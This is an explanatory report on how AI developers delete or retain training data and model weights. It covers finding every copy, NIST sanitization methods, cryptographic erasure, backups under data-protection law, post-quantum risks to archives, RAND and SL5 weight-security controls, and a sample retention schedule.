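The retailer can delete the training chats because the disputed conversation took place after training. But if the customer argued that the model had learned to make false promises from those chats, the litigation hold could cover all 200,000 of them.

A customer service model is usually not high-risk under the AI Act, so the ten-year and six-month minimums wouldn't apply even after they take effect. They could apply if the retailer also used the model to decide which customers can buy on credit. The retailer would then have to keep the technical documentation for ten years, but it could still delete the chats.

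## How can data and weights be deleted from every copy, including backups?

A developer has to find every copy, then erase it or destroy the keys needed to decrypt it. Destroying keys is often the only practical option for cloud storage and locked backups, but it works only if the developer encrypted the files before storing them.

### Why pressing delete isn't enough

When someone deletes a file, the storage system often just marks the space as free and overwrites it later. Google Cloud said in May 2024 that a deleted project may first go through a recovery period of up to 30 days, in case the deletion was a mistake. Clearing the data from active systems generally takes Google about two months from the request. Google also makes daily, weekly and monthly backups of those systems, and the last one containing the data can take up to 180 days to expire.

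That process covers only the copies that Google makes. A developer that wants to delete a dataset or checkpoint may have to look in several other places:

| Copy | How it comes about | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | The storage service copies the file to another data centre | Replication settings |
| Snapshot or backup | A scheduled job copies a whole disk or folder | Backup catalogue |
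| Cache | A machine keeps a local copy so that it can load the file faster | Drives in training and serving machines |
| Researcher's copy | Someone downloads the file for an experiment | Download logs and the researcher |
| Supplier's copy | The developer sends data out for labelling or processing | Contracts and transfer records |
| Derived dataset or model | Someone filters the data or fine-tunes the model | Provenance records |

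### Finding the copies

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, July 2025 draft) assumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is, and warns that an organisation that doesn't will probably lose control of some of it. A developer therefore needs an inventory that lists each item's hash, owner, encryption key and every known location.

Software can find unlisted copies of a file, even renamed ones, by hashing every file in storage and looking for matches. Compressing a copy, quantizing it or converting it from pickle to safetensors changes its hash, so the search will miss it.

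Provenance records can fill that gap if each one lists the item's parent. To find everything made from a base model, the developer searches for records that list it as the parent, then for records that list any of those results, and continues until a search finds nothing new. Whether to delete the descendants too depends on the reason for the deletion. The developer can keep the fine-tuned versions if the base model is just out of date, but must delete them if a regulator has ordered the deletion of every model trained on certain data.

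Even a good inventory can miss a copy, so the developer should also search storage directly. OpenAI at first missed a checkpoint when it sealed its prototype.

### Clearing, purging and destroying

NIST's guide SP 800-88 Revision 2 describes three methods for making stored data unrecoverable. Clearing overwrites all the space that a user can normally reach, or resets the device if overwriting isn't possible. This prevents recovery with ordinary software. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a well-equipped laboratory, but may leave the device usable. Destroying does the same but leaves the device unusable, for example by melting or burning it.

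Clearing can miss data because many drives have more space than users can reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical space, of which users can reach 900 GB. Overwriting the 900 GB could leave old data in the other 124 GB, which is almost enough space for the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model.

The draft also advises against some familiar practices. Overwriting a disk many times protects data little better than a single pass, so anyone who needs more protection should purge or destroy the disk instead. Degaussing, which erases a disk with a strong magnetic field, doesn't work on flash drives because they don't store data magnetically. Shredding suits only the least sensitive data because modern drives store so much in a small area.

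NIST published the final version of its media sanitization guidelines in September 2025. The guidelines refer readers to other standards for most technical details but expand the guidance on cryptographic erasure, according to NIST's notice of the changes, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025).

Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging that suits the cloud because customers can't reach the physical disks. According to the draft, it "may be the only viable option" there.

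| Method | Can a cloud customer use it? |
|---|---|
| Clearing | Not reliably, because the customer can't reach every place where the service has stored the data |
| Purging with a drive's built-in erase command | No, only the provider can |
| Cryptographic erasure | Yes, if the customer can have every copy of the key destroyed |
| Destroying the drive | No, only the provider can |

Google overwrites its retired drives with zeros and crushes or shreds any that it can't erase. This protects against someone recovering data from an old drive, but the customer can't control when the drives are erased or destroyed.

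### Cryptographic erasure for one checkpoint

Suppose a developer wants to be able to delete the 980 GB checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model. It has to prepare before saving the file:

1. The training software creates a random key for this checkpoint alone and encrypts the file before writing it to storage.
2. A separate key service encrypts that key with a second one, called a wrapping key, which also belongs to this checkpoint alone. The software stores the wrapped key beside the checkpoint and erases the unwrapped one.
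3. Replicas and backups copy the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped key. The wrapping key stays in the key service and its own backup.
4. When an authorised machine needs the checkpoint, the key service unwraps the key and logs the request.
5. To delete the checkpoint, staff destroy the wrapping key in the service and in the service's backup. They also check that no machine still holds the unwrapped key.
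6. Staff try to open the checkpoint from live storage and from a backup, and confirm that both attempts fail.

The encrypted files remain, but nobody can read them. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, reports that NIST's final guide requires encryption with at least 128-bit strength. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

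Destroying a key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file it encrypts. At 32 bytes each, separate keys for all 523 checkpoints from Lablup's run would take up less than 17 kilobytes.

The developer should also keep proof of the deletion. NIST's draft recommends a certificate that records the method, the tool, how staff checked the result, and who did the work and when. For this checkpoint, the certificate should also list every copy of the key and the backups that still contain the encrypted file. A failed attempt to open the file shows that the developer no longer has a working key in the expected place, but someone could have copied the key earlier. The key service's log may help staff check for that.

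### How cryptographic erasure fails

Destroying the encryption key has no effect on an unencrypted copy. A machine has to decrypt a checkpoint to load it, and may leave a readable copy on its drive. If a developer turns on encryption after storing data on a disk, some of the old unencrypted data may remain there. NIST's draft says not to rely on cryptographic erasure in that case.

If a copy of the encryption key survives, it makes every encrypted copy of the data or weights readable again. The key might survive in a backup of the key service, in a log, or with an outside firm that holds it for emergencies. The developer can't avoid making copies of the key, because losing the only one would make a checkpoint it still needs unreadable. It has to make only a few, record where they are, and destroy all of them later.

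Sharing one key between many items makes selective deletion difficult. If all of Lablup's checkpoints used the same key and the team wanted to keep only 23 of them, it would have to re-encrypt those 23 with new keys before destroying the shared key. At 1,295 GB each, they total about 30 terabytes. The team would also have to back them up again, because their old backups would be unreadable without the shared key.

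### Deleting a record from a locked backup

When someone asks a developer to delete a record, the record may also be in an immutable backup whose lock hasn't expired. European regulators disagree about this problem.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts that a record may stay in a backup until the organisation overwrites it on schedule. The organisation must explain this to the person concerned and put the data "beyond use". According to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the ICO's conditions for that are that the organisation does not use the data in decisions about the person or give another organisation access to it. The organisation must also keep the data secure and commit to deleting it when possible.

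Poland's regulator is stricter. In its November 2025 bulletin, quoted in ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*, it says that organisations must delete the data from backups too and should use backup systems that allow this. Yun (2026) writes in *How To Delete Personal Data From Backups* that regulators accept that removing one person's data from an immutable backup isn't practical. That seems too general, given the Polish position.

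Organisations usually combine three measures. The first is a fixed expiry date for every backup. Jisc's *GDPR* (2017) recommends keeping each backup for about as long as it would take to notice that data had gone missing. It treats archives separately. Yearly snapshots that help a developer recover from data poisoning discovered late are closer to archives, and need their own justification if they contain personal data.

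Organisations also restrict restoration, so that staff can use a backup to recover from a loss but not to look up old records or train a model. Finally, they keep a list of deletions and reapply it after every restore.

The list matters because restoring a backup can bring back deleted records. Suppose a developer makes a backup every night and locks each one for 90 days. It deletes a person's record on March 10, so the last backup containing the record is from March 9 and expires on June 7. On March 20 an intruder damages the corpus, and the developer restores the March 9 backup, including the deleted record. If nobody notices, the March 21 backup will also contain the record and stay locked until June 19, and each later nightly backup will keep the record for another day.

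The developer can prevent this by deleting the record again before anyone uses the restored corpus. It has to store its list of deleted records outside the backup, or the restore will replace the list with the March 9 version, which doesn't include the record. The list should identify records by number so that it doesn't preserve the deleted data. The developer needs to keep each entry until the last backup containing that record has expired.

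Encrypting each person's data with its own key would avoid most of the wait. Destroying the key makes that person's data unreadable in every backup at once, without changing the backups. Google describes the same advantage for its own backups. This could work for chat logs, which a developer can sort by user, but would be much harder for web pages that each mention many people. The developer also has to ensure that restoring the key service doesn't bring back destroyed keys.

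### Could someone open a stolen archive years later?

A thief who steals an encrypted archive without a usable key can keep it and wait for a way to break the encryption. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

The weak point is likely to be the encryption protecting the key. Developers typically encrypt large files with a fast cipher such as AES, but they may encrypt the AES key itself with an older public-key method such as RSA. A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA, allowing a thief with the archive, the encrypted key and the matching public key to recover the AES key and read the files.

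Even if the developer destroys its private RSA key after the theft, the thief could use a future quantum computer to work out that key from the public one. Wrapping the AES key again with a newer method doesn't help, since the thief already has the copy wrapped with RSA. An immutable backup may also contain that copy until its lock expires. The developer therefore has to replace RSA before the theft.

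In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for resisting quantum computers, including ML-KEM, which protects keys, and ML-DSA, which is for digital signatures. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum method for attacking some of the mathematics behind both, found by an unreleased Claude model. As The Block's *'A complete nothingburger': Anthropic releases lattice cryptography research* (2026) explains, the method is faster than earlier ones only for problems far larger than those in use. For real key sizes, it is much slower than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

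A group of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on December 3, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards and said it would speed up the retirement of older methods such as RSA. NIST hasn't yet given new dates.

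So ML-KEM remains a sensible choice for a new archive, and staying with RSA would be riskier. But the results lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the type of mathematics that ML-KEM uses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the cryptographers recommend combining methods based on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one method is easy to replace. A developer can prepare to replace a method by recording in its inventory which method protects each key.

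AES has held up too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, but the attack doesn't affect any system in use.

Replacing RSA matters most for archives of private data, which can stay sensitive long after an ordinary checkpoint has lost its value.

### What deletion can't undo

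Deletion can't remove a stolen copy, but cryptographic erasure can help if the thief has only encrypted files. If the wrapping key is an AES key and the thief has no copy of it, destroying the key prevents the thief from stealing it in a second break-in.

Deleting a corpus doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. A developer that retrains the affected models without the data also has to find and delete every copy of the old versions.

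## Which retention practices are proposed, and how strong is the case for them?

Security agencies and researchers mostly advise developers to delete working copies when a task ends and to keep a few well-protected copies of whatever they may need again. They also advise tracking where every copy is. They rarely set a time limit for weights or training data, so each developer must choose its own. The evidence is fairly good for tracking copies and checking them before reuse, but weak for any particular retention period.

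### How deletion and immutable backups fit together

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It is for organisations that run AI systems made by someone else, so it has little to offer on the hundreds of checkpoints that a training run leaves behind. Two of its recommendations seem to conflict:

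- When a process that exposes data or models ends, the organisation should automatically delete components such as training models and encryption keys, so that nobody can recover them.
- The organisation should use an immutable backup system, if its needs call for one, so that nobody can change any stored object, especially logs.

If the backup system copies everything, the deletion isn't final until the lock on the backup expires. The agencies don't explain how to combine deletion with locked backups, but they do recommend archiving an encrypted copy of each model release, with its hash or key in a separate vault, and being able to return quickly to the last version that worked properly. This suggests that an organisation can keep its releases and logs and delete the copies a job makes while it runs.

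Suppose a hospital buys a model and fine-tunes it on its own records. It would archive the finished model, its hash and the logs. It would delete the intermediate versions, the decrypted records on the training machine and the temporary keys. For the deletion to work, the hospital has to leave the temporary folders out of the immutable backup, or encrypt them with a key it stores elsewhere. If the backup system also locks a copy of every key, nobody can destroy those keys early, and cryptographic erasure fails.

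NSA and its partners also recommend putting models, data and tests under version control, which records every change and so helps staff notice tampering. But version control systems normally keep old versions of a file after someone deletes the current one, and the guidance sets no time limit for removing those old versions.

### Training data: append-only storage and short retention

NSA's *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 with most of the same partners, covers the data used to train and run AI systems. The agencies recommend a signed, append-only database "where feasible". Staff can add entries to it but can't change old ones. If someone crops a picture, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops training and audits the whole database.

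An append-only database is a good defence against an intruder who alters a stored corpus, but it can only grow. A picture that staff edit five times takes up six entries. The agencies accept that developers may need to delete older material that is no longer relevant, but they don't define "relevant" or explain how to delete from an append-only store. Developers could keep only hashes and descriptions in the append-only record and store the data separately, so that they could delete a document without changing the record that it existed.

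OWASP's *General controls* comes closest to a policy of deleting by default. Under its "short retain" control, developers should remove or anonymise data once they no longer need it, or when the law requires. The related "data minimize" control applies earlier, and under it developers should remove fields and records that make no real difference to how well the model works. They can identify these by experiment. For example, a model that sorts customer complaints probably doesn't need phone numbers. The developer may keep a customer number outside the training data to find the record if the customer asks for deletion.

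However, OWASP lets developers keep the original data separately, with access controls, "for future use". Without a stated use and an end date, that exception could cover almost anything.

### RAND's rules on where copies may be

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND focuses more on where copies are kept than on how old they are. It recommends moving all copies of the weights to a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. It also sets five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the one below. At Level 2, the developer searches for untracked copies. At Level 3, the developer keeps the weights in only a few centrally managed places.

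If a researcher copies a model to a workstation for an experiment and forgets about the copy, a Level 2 search should find it. At Level 3, the researcher would have to run the experiment where the weights already are. RAND considers this practical because most work with a model doesn't require read access to the whole file, so staff can use an interface that makes copying difficult.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of RAND's report by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote it, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. One is through extra copies that nobody monitors properly, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*. RAND's rule doesn't depend on a copy's age. It allows a three-year-old checkpoint in a managed vault but not the forgotten copy on the workstation, even on its first day. Searching for extra copies should still reduce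 over-retention, because it finds files that nobody would otherwise know to delete.

RAND's newer guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, tells developers to keep weights on secure servers instead of local devices, check them regularly with hashes and maintain a central inventory. The inventory covers only models in production, so it would miss failed experiments and mid-training checkpoints. The guide also recommends regular backups of the weights and lists model theft among the threats they reduce. The theft claim is hard to justify, because backups help a developer recover from damage but give a thief more copies to steal.

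RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, from the same guide, include immutable backups and the tracked destruction of old hardware. The only retention period listed there is 90 days, for camera footage and entry logs at computing facilities. A separate RAND entry, *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging an AI system's stored memory when it is no longer needed, but doesn't specify a number of days.

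### What the SL5 Standard adds

Level 5, the highest on RAND's scale, is for systems that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of the requirements for reaching that level. It would require the most sensitive models to be kept in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Two people would have to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian.

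Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave each day, so that copying a model out would take too long even if nobody noticed. The draft leaves the limit open. With an invented limit of 1 GB a day, the theft would take:

| File | Size | Time to copy out |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint, 70 billion parameters | 980 GB | 2.7 years |
| 16-bit weights, 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 140 days |
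| The same weights, quantized to 4 bits | 35 GB | 35 days |
| 16-bit weights of an old model, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 14 days |

The draft notes that the method only works if the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. A limit designed for the newest model may therefore do little to protect a small, old one in the same enclave.

The SL5 draft doesn't limit how long weights or training data can be kept, and it has no rule for disposing of them. The only inventory it requires is of suppliers. But the draft is written as an addition to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which has its own controls for retention and disposal.

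The clearest retention advice from Thiergart and colleagues is to save samples of the poisoned data that screening catches, so that developers can study the attacks. They also advise developers to record which version of the screening software checked which data, and to recheck the data when the software improves significantly, which is possible only if the developer still has it. NSA and its partners, by contrast, advise against storing suspicious data at all. A developer can follow both by keeping suspicious data out of the training store and putting a few samples where no training job can read them.

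### Delete by default, keep everything, or keep a small archive

Supporters of deleting by default argue that nobody can steal a file that no longer exists. Under this practice, every item gets a deletion date, and anyone who wants to keep it longer has to give a reason.

None of these bodies recommends keeping everything, but the argument for it is reasonable. Storage costs much less than training, nobody can predict which file an investigation will need, and well-secured storage can protect 500 checkpoints as well as five. A developer that keeps everything can also spend its effort on security instead of deciding what to delete.

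A small restricted archive is a compromise in which the developer deletes most files on schedule but keeps a few that it couldn't easily replace, under tighter control than the rest of its storage. OWASP's guide to development-time threats supports the access restrictions, as it includes a control for keeping sensitive data and models in separate areas that only the people working on them can enter.

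The table compares the three policies. The costs are for one run that trains a 70-billion-parameter model and saves 500 full checkpoints, with storage priced at two cents per gigabyte per month. Deleting by default leaves only the final weights, while the archive holds the final weights and 12 full checkpoints.

| Test | Delete by default | Keep everything under strong protection | Small restricted archive |
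|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Little to steal beyond the models in service | One break-in could expose everything | Few files, but possibly the most valuable ones |
| Poisoning | Few old files to alter, but perhaps no clean copy | Probably has a clean copy, if staff can identify it | Has a clean copy if the snapshots go back far enough |
| Extraction | Removes old models that memorized private data | Leaves old and new versions for a thief to compare | Safe only if it excludes models trained on deleted records |
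| Recovery | Poor if the problem comes to light late | Best | Good for problems the developer planned for |
| Storage cost | About $3 a month | $9,800 a month | About $240 a month |

The cost of keeping everything also grows with each run. After five such runs, it would be $49,000 a month, or nearly $600,000 a year. That is less than the $2.75 million in computing time that Olmo's developers reported for a smaller model, so cost alone doesn't determine whether to keep everything.

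For theft, invented numbers help to separate the effect of deletion from that of better security. Suppose a shared research folder has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, a restricted archive has a 0.2% chance, and a thief who gets in takes every checkpoint. The average number of checkpoints stolen per year would be:

- 500 in the research folder: 500 × 2% = 10
- 500 in the archive: 500 × 0.2% = 1
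- 12 in the research folder: 12 × 2% = 0.24
- 12 in the archive: 12 × 0.2% = 0.024

Either step alone prevents most of the expected loss, and together they prevent nearly all of it. But this assumes every checkpoint is equally valuable. If the 488 deleted ones were failed or half-trained versions, they would be worth little to a thief, and protecting the other 12 would matter far more than deleting them.

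The case for keeping everything depends mostly on whether a large store can stay as secure as a small one. Developers who keep everything usually do so because they want to use it, and each researcher or program with access gives attackers another way in. An archive that is opened only twice a year is easier to defend, but someone has to choose what goes into it before knowing what will go wrong. Taking snapshots at regular intervals helps because it doesn't depend on predicting the problem.

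For most developers of closed models, the best policy is probably to delete by default and keep a small archive for stated exceptions. An open project such as Olmo doesn't need to worry about theft, so it can keep everything if it protects its own copies from tampering.

### A sample retention schedule

The retention periods below are for a hypothetical developer with 150 staff that trains one 70-billion-parameter model a year. It fine-tunes versions for business customers in Europe and the US, and an outside firm labels some of its data. **The periods are illustrative** and don't come from any law or standard unless the reason given cites one.

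| Item | Purpose | Owner | Period | Storage | Check before reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-recovery checkpoints | Resume the run | Training lead | Until two newer ones pass a hash check | Training cluster | Compare hashes |
| 12 checkpoints from across the run | Restart from before an attack | Training lead | 12 months after release | Restricted archive | Check signature, then test for backdoors before and after fine-tuning |
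| Monthly corpus snapshots | Restore clean data | Data lead | 12 months | Restricted archive | Compare hashes and reapply the deletion list |
| Corpus behind a model in use | Trace poison | Security lead | Six months after the last such model retires | Restricted archive | Compare hashes and look for withdrawn sources |
| Raw user chats | Choose training examples | Product lead | 90 days | Separate encrypted store | Remove names and credentials |
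| Labelling firm's copies | Correct errors | Supplier manager | 60 days after delivery | Firm's own system | No reuse |
| Evaluation sets | Compare models | Evaluation lead | Until the test is out of use, with a yearly review | Restricted folder | Check that no questions are in the training data |
| Retired model's weights | Investigate complaints | Operations lead | 12 months | Restricted archive | Check signature and run on an isolated machine |
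| Version replaced after a deletion request | Fall back if the new version fails | Privacy lead | 14 days | Locked store with its own key | Get the privacy lead's approval |
| Variant with refusals reduced | Safety tests | Safety lead | 30 days after the test report | Isolated test machines | Get two people's approval |
| Failed experiments | Compare results | Whoever started the run | 30 days | Research storage | Compare hashes |
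| Hashes, provenance records and proof of deletion | Check files and find copies | Security lead | 10 years | Separate system | Check signature |

The reasons are as follows:

- **Crash-recovery checkpoints:** The newest one may turn out to be damaged, so the team needs the one before it too.
- **Checkpoints from across the run:** The next yearly model should have replaced this one after 12 months. If products still depend on it, the training lead can extend the period.
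- **Corpus snapshots:** A year is a guess at how long poison might go unnoticed. It is about twice the 184 days in the earlier poisoning example.
- **Corpus behind a model in use:** A backdoor could appear at any time while customers use the model, and some reports will arrive late. Any personal data in the corpus may have to go sooner.
- **Raw user chats:** The developer updates its models every quarter, so 90 days is long enough to choose examples. The same limit would probably have removed most of the logs stolen from Cursor.
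- **Labelling firm's copies:** Two months gives staff time to check the work and settle disputes over pay.
- **Evaluation sets:** These are useful for as long as the developer compares new models with old ones, so a yearly review makes more sense than a fixed date.
- **Retired model:** Customers may report harm after the model has gone. A developer with Anthropic's aims would keep it much longer.
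- **Version replaced after a deletion request:** This is the shortest fixed period because a thief could compare the old and new versions. Two weeks should be enough to notice that the new version doesn't work.
- **Variant with refusals reduced:** A thief could use it immediately, while the safety team could make another from the released model fairly cheaply.
- **Failed experiments:** A month is enough to write up the results. This rule probably removes more data than any other.
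- **Records:** They take up little space and stay useful after the files have gone. Ten years matches the longest documentation period in the EU AI Act.

Software should enforce these dates, because people forget. It could delete a file that has no owner or no end date after 30 days, and warn the team a week before. When an employee leaves, a manager would take over that person's files. Any extension needs a reason and a new end date. A litigation hold suspends deletion for the records it covers.

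### Which advice has good evidence behind it?

Checking data and models before reuse has the best experimental support. NSA and its partners base their advice about web datasets on 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues, which supports hashing web data at collection and checking it at each download.

Experiments also support deleting an old model promptly after retraining it to remove someone's data. Wu and colleagues recovered more text when they used both versions of a model than when they used only one. Other experiments support keeping data. For example, the tracing tool built by Shan and colleagues needs the whole training set.

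Diluting any poisoned examples is a poor reason to keep a large stock of old data. In the 2025 sheet, the agencies suggest adding clean training data to outnumber poisoned examples if there are only a few. That advice now looks doubtful, because later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Clarke and colleagues suggest that extra clean data may not help and can even backfire.

The advice to track and centralise copies rests on expert judgement and real incidents. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and used the interviews as a main source for its recommendations. It reports that the experts sometimes disagreed significantly. It included an attack method only if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them knew of unpublished cases. This is good evidence that the attacks are possible,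 but it doesn't measure how much centralising copies reduces theft. RAND also limited its study to the theft of weights, so it didn't consider how useful old copies are for recovering from tampering.

Recent incidents support this. OpenAI missed a checkpoint while sealing its prototype, and Notion seems to have had no reliable list of its files at Fireworks. Either problem would have undermined any retention schedule, even one with short periods.

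OWASP advises deleting data once its purpose ends, but it cites no study and relies on what it calls general best practice. The Blackbaud and Cursor breaches support the advice, because intruders took old records in both. Deletion must also reduce what a thief can take, but it's unclear from this reasoning alone whether the reduction is large enough to justify losing the data.

The choice between 30 days, 90 days and a year has the weakest support. Neither the NSA sheets nor OWASP's retention control includes a figure for how much a shorter period reduces losses. A company that has had a breach could calculate one from its own records by counting how many of the stolen files were older than a given limit. If 7,000 of 10,000 stolen files were more than six months old, a six-month limit would have cut the number stolen by 70%. The company would also need to check what was in the other 3,000,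 because a single working password there could matter more than all 7,000 older files.
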